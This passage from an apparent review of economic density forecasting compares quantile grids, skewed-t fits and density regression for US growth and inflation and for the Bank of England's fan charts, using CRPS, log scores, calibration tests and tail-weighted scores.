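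The log scores depend heavily on the tails. The grid with ordinary regressions lost 0.23 per forecast one quarter ahead, or 21 points over the 92 quarters. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the log score results mainly to forecasting failures in the global financial crisis, and a few outcomes far out in a thin normal tail could easily account for that loss. The equal-weights forecasts, which lose the tails, had the worst log scores, particularly in the recession, but were as good as the interpolated grids under the CRPS. For these reasons the paper puts more weight on the CRPS. The CRPS suits a comparison of overall accuracy but is a poor test of whether the peaks are real.

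The skewed-t did worse on calibration. Mitchell and colleagues used a test by Rossi and Sekhposyan, which compares the cumulative distribution of the PITs with the straight line that a calibrated forecast would produce. Every method passed in sample, when the regressions used all the data. Out of sample, the test rejected calibration for the skewed-t at both horizons, while the PITs of the grid with the Minnesota prior were closer to the line. The critical values are only approximate here because they assume a rolling window of fixed length, and the regressions used an expanding one.

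The choice of predictors mattered at least as much as the step from quantiles to density. Dropping the NFCI worsened the skewed-t's CRPS from 1.27 to 1.32 at one quarter but improved it from 0.98 to 0.96 at one year. The PITs were closer to uniform without the NFCI for all the methods. The NFCI clearly improved the in-sample description of downside risk, but its out-of-sample results were mixed.

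Evidence from the euro area also suggests that the choice of predictors deserves attention. Chahad and colleagues searched about 350 indicators in nine groups and allowed up to five in a model, each from a different group. For both growth and inflation, these models gave more accurate densities than single-indicator models at nearly every horizon and by nearly every measure. Chahad and colleagues attribute the gain to the different information in each group, not to the larger number of regressors.

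### US inflation since the late 1990s

Schröder makes the most direct comparison of a grid with density regression, forecasting US core PCE inflation, which excludes food and energy, with data from 1974 to 2024. The first forecasts use the first half of the sample, and each later one adds the next quarter's data. The mixture of regressions and the interpolated grid use the same ten predictors. A third model, UC-SV, is a standard benchmark that treats inflation as a slowly moving trend plus noise whose volatility changes over time.

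The calibration columns below give the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative PITs and the straight line, multiplied by the square root of the number of forecasts. With about 100 forecasts, a value of 2 means a gap of about 20 percentage points. For forecasts one quarter ahead, values above roughly 1.35 reject correct calibration at the 5 percent level.

| Quarters ahead | Calibration: density regression | Calibration: grid | CRPS: density regression | CRPS: grid | CRPS: UC-SV |
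|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.39 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 2.20 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 2.13 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Density regression is better calibrated than the grid at every horizon up to eight quarters, but its CRPS is never lower and is 27 percent higher at eight quarters.

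A forecast can be better calibrated and still less accurate, because calibration does not measure precision. Suppose growth is the sum of a predictable part with standard deviation 1.5 and an unpredictable part with standard deviation 2. A forecaster who ignores the predictable part and always issues the long-run distribution is perfectly calibrated and has an average CRPS of 1.41. A second forecaster knows the predictable part but is overconfident and uses a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 2 for the unpredictable part. Only 78 percent of outcomes fall inside this forecaster's 90 percent intervals, yet the average CRPS is lower, at 1.15.

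At the long horizons, density regression placed the centre of the distribution less accurately than the grid did. At eight quarters, the root mean squared error of its point forecasts was 19 percent higher than that of UC-SV, while the grid's was 2 percent lower. The mixture has many parameters for such a short sample, so estimation error is a likely cause.

Schröder's text states that density regression improves on UC-SV at longer horizons, but in the table its CRPS at eight quarters is worse, at 0.84 against 0.73 for UC-SV. The conflict seems to come from the signs of the check losses, which the paper prints as negative numbers with a note that smaller values are better. If the losses are these numbers without their minus signs, then by the CRPS identity the seven levels reported for density regression at eight quarters imply a CRPS of about 0.86, close to the 0.84 in the table. A score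 of −0.26 is therefore worse than one of −0.16, and treating the more negative number as better reverses the ranking. The paper also finds that the flexible models gain most when professional forecasters disagree. That finding is based on plots of the same scores, so it may need the same correction.

The results for the other inflation measures are more mixed. Density regression did better at short horizons for headline inflation, which includes food and energy and is more volatile. The table gives the CRPS for both consumer price indices.

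| Quarters ahead | Headline CPI: density regression | Headline CPI: grid | Core CPI: density regression | Core CPI: grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.38 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 1.59 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

Across four inflation measures and six horizons, the grid has the lower CRPS in 18 of 24 cases, density regression has it in five, and they tie in one. These cases are far from independent, since the four measures move together and the errors at long horizons overlap. Schröder tests each method only against UC-SV, so we don't know whether the gap between the grid and density regression is statistically significant.

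In early 2021, the grid and UC-SV both centred their forecasts for the first quarter of 2022 near the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target. The density regression's forecast had two peaks, a small one near the target and a much larger one close to the high inflation that followed. For the last quarter of 2023, both flexible methods predicted more inflation than occurred. The density regression's 2021 forecast is impressive, but it is one success from a model with a higher average CRPS, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which peak to trust.

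The growth and inflation studies can't be combined to rank all three methods. Both include the interpolated grid, but Mitchell and colleagues compare it with a skewed-t fitted to the quantiles, while Schröder compares it with a mixture of regressions. The studies also differ in target variable, period, predictors and estimator, so using the grid to infer how the skewed-t compares with the mixture would be guesswork. Neither study scores all three methods on the same data, and no other published study seems to have done so.

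### Scores for the tails

A forecaster who cares mainly about bad outcomes may want a score that gives the lower tail more weight. The CRPS identity makes this easy:

weighted CRPS = 2 ∫ w(τ) ρτ(y − Q(τ)) dτ

Gneiting and Ranjan proposed this score. With w(τ) = (1 − τ)², the 5 percent level gets a weight of 0.90 and the 95 percent level gets 0.0025. The score remains proper because the true quantile minimises the expected check loss at each level.

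Scoring only the quarters in which growth turned out badly rewards permanent pessimism. Suppose growth is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and a pessimist always forecasts a mean of −1 with the same standard deviation. Over all quarters, the correct forecast has the better log score by 1.1 points on average, but in quarters with negative growth, the pessimist is ahead by 1.2 points on average. To emphasize the lower tail, the weights in a score must depend on the quantile level or on a threshold fixed beforehand, not on which quarters turned out to be bad.

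Using weighted scores, Mitchell and colleagues found that the interpolated grid with the Minnesota prior still beat the skewed-t on US growth, but only modestly. Their calibration tests for separate regions show a larger difference in the upper half of the distribution than in the left tail, so the skewed-t's calibration failure is not mainly about downside risk.

For core inflation the tails differ far more. The next table gives Schröder's check losses without their minus signs, so lower is better.

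| Quarters ahead | 5% level: density regression | 5% level: grid | 95% level: density regression | 95% level: grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

At four quarters, the two methods have the same CRPS of 0.59, but density regression is much better in the upper tail and much worse in the lower one. A central bank more worried about an inflation surge than about deflation would have preferred density regression at that horizon. Much of its upper-tail advantage probably comes from the single surge of 2021 and 2022.

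Tail scores are also noisy. For a correct normal forecast, the standard deviation of the check loss at the 5 percent level is slightly larger than its mean, because the few outcomes below the forecast quantile have an average loss more than four times that of the others. With 92 independent forecasts, the standard error of the average loss is about 11 percent of its value. Comparing two methods on the same outcomes reduces this noise, but overlapping forecast errors increase it.

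### Growth-at-risk and the Bank of England's fan charts

Central banks also publish densities that rely on judgement. The Bank of England has issued fan charts for UK GDP growth since 1997, each based on a two-piece normal distribution. The Bank's forecasting models and its Monetary Policy Committee's judgement determine the mode, while past forecast errors and further judgement determine the width and skew.

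*When Growth-at-Risk Hits the Fan* (Lloyd, Mantoan and Manuel, 2023, early draft) compares these fans with quantile regressions estimated on a panel of advanced economies. The regressions predict growth from stock market volatility, the three-year change in the credit-to-GDP ratio, and past growth. Each forecast uses only data up to the forecast date, with the GDP figures available at the time. The table gives the check loss of the quantile regressions divided by that of the fan chart, so values below 1 favour the regressions. The last column applies the CRPS identity to the five levels.

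| Quarters ahead | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | Approximate CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| 12 | 0.74 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

At eight quarters, the regressions are 24 percent better than the fans at the 5 percent level but 28 percent worse at the median, and their approximate CRPS is 16 percent higher. The fans passed the calibration test at all four horizons, while the regressions failed in the upper quantiles at one and twelve quarters. Lloyd and colleagues fitted a two-piece normal to the estimated quantiles for that test, so part of the regressions' failure may come from the fitted shape.

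The left-tail gain plausibly comes from the regressions' use of credit growth. Credit grew quickly in the UK before the financial crisis, so the regressions produced wider and more left-skewed densities than the Bank's. After the crisis, they kept predicting a higher mode than the Bank, perhaps because they did not capture the slowdown in the economy's potential growth. The size of the left-tail gain is uncertain because the sample contains only one severe recession and forecasts eight and twelve quarters ahead overlap heavily.

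The result depended on the panel. When Lloyd and colleagues estimated the regressions on UK data alone, the check loss at the 5 percent level rose from 0.33 to 0.72 at eight quarters and from 0.45 to 1.08 at twelve. The UK sample starts in 1981, so early forecasts of the 5 percent quantile had only a few observations below the fitted line. The difference between the panel and UK-only regressions is larger than any difference between density methods in the US growth comparison.

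At longer horizons, combining the two sources kept most of the left-tail gain and avoided the loss of accuracy at the centre. At eight quarters, the combined forecast's loss was 77 percent of the fan chart's at the 5 percent level and 98 percent at the median. At one quarter, the combination was 24 percent worse than the fan chart at the median, so a central bank would want to combine only at the longer horizons, or only in the tail.

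*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) also compares quantile regressions with the Bank's fan charts. It finds that the regressions outperform the fans in some respects, especially in the tails, which is similar to the earlier results. It also finds the inflation fans relatively well calibrated and the GDP fans less so, which is a less favourable result for the GDP fans than in the earlier work.
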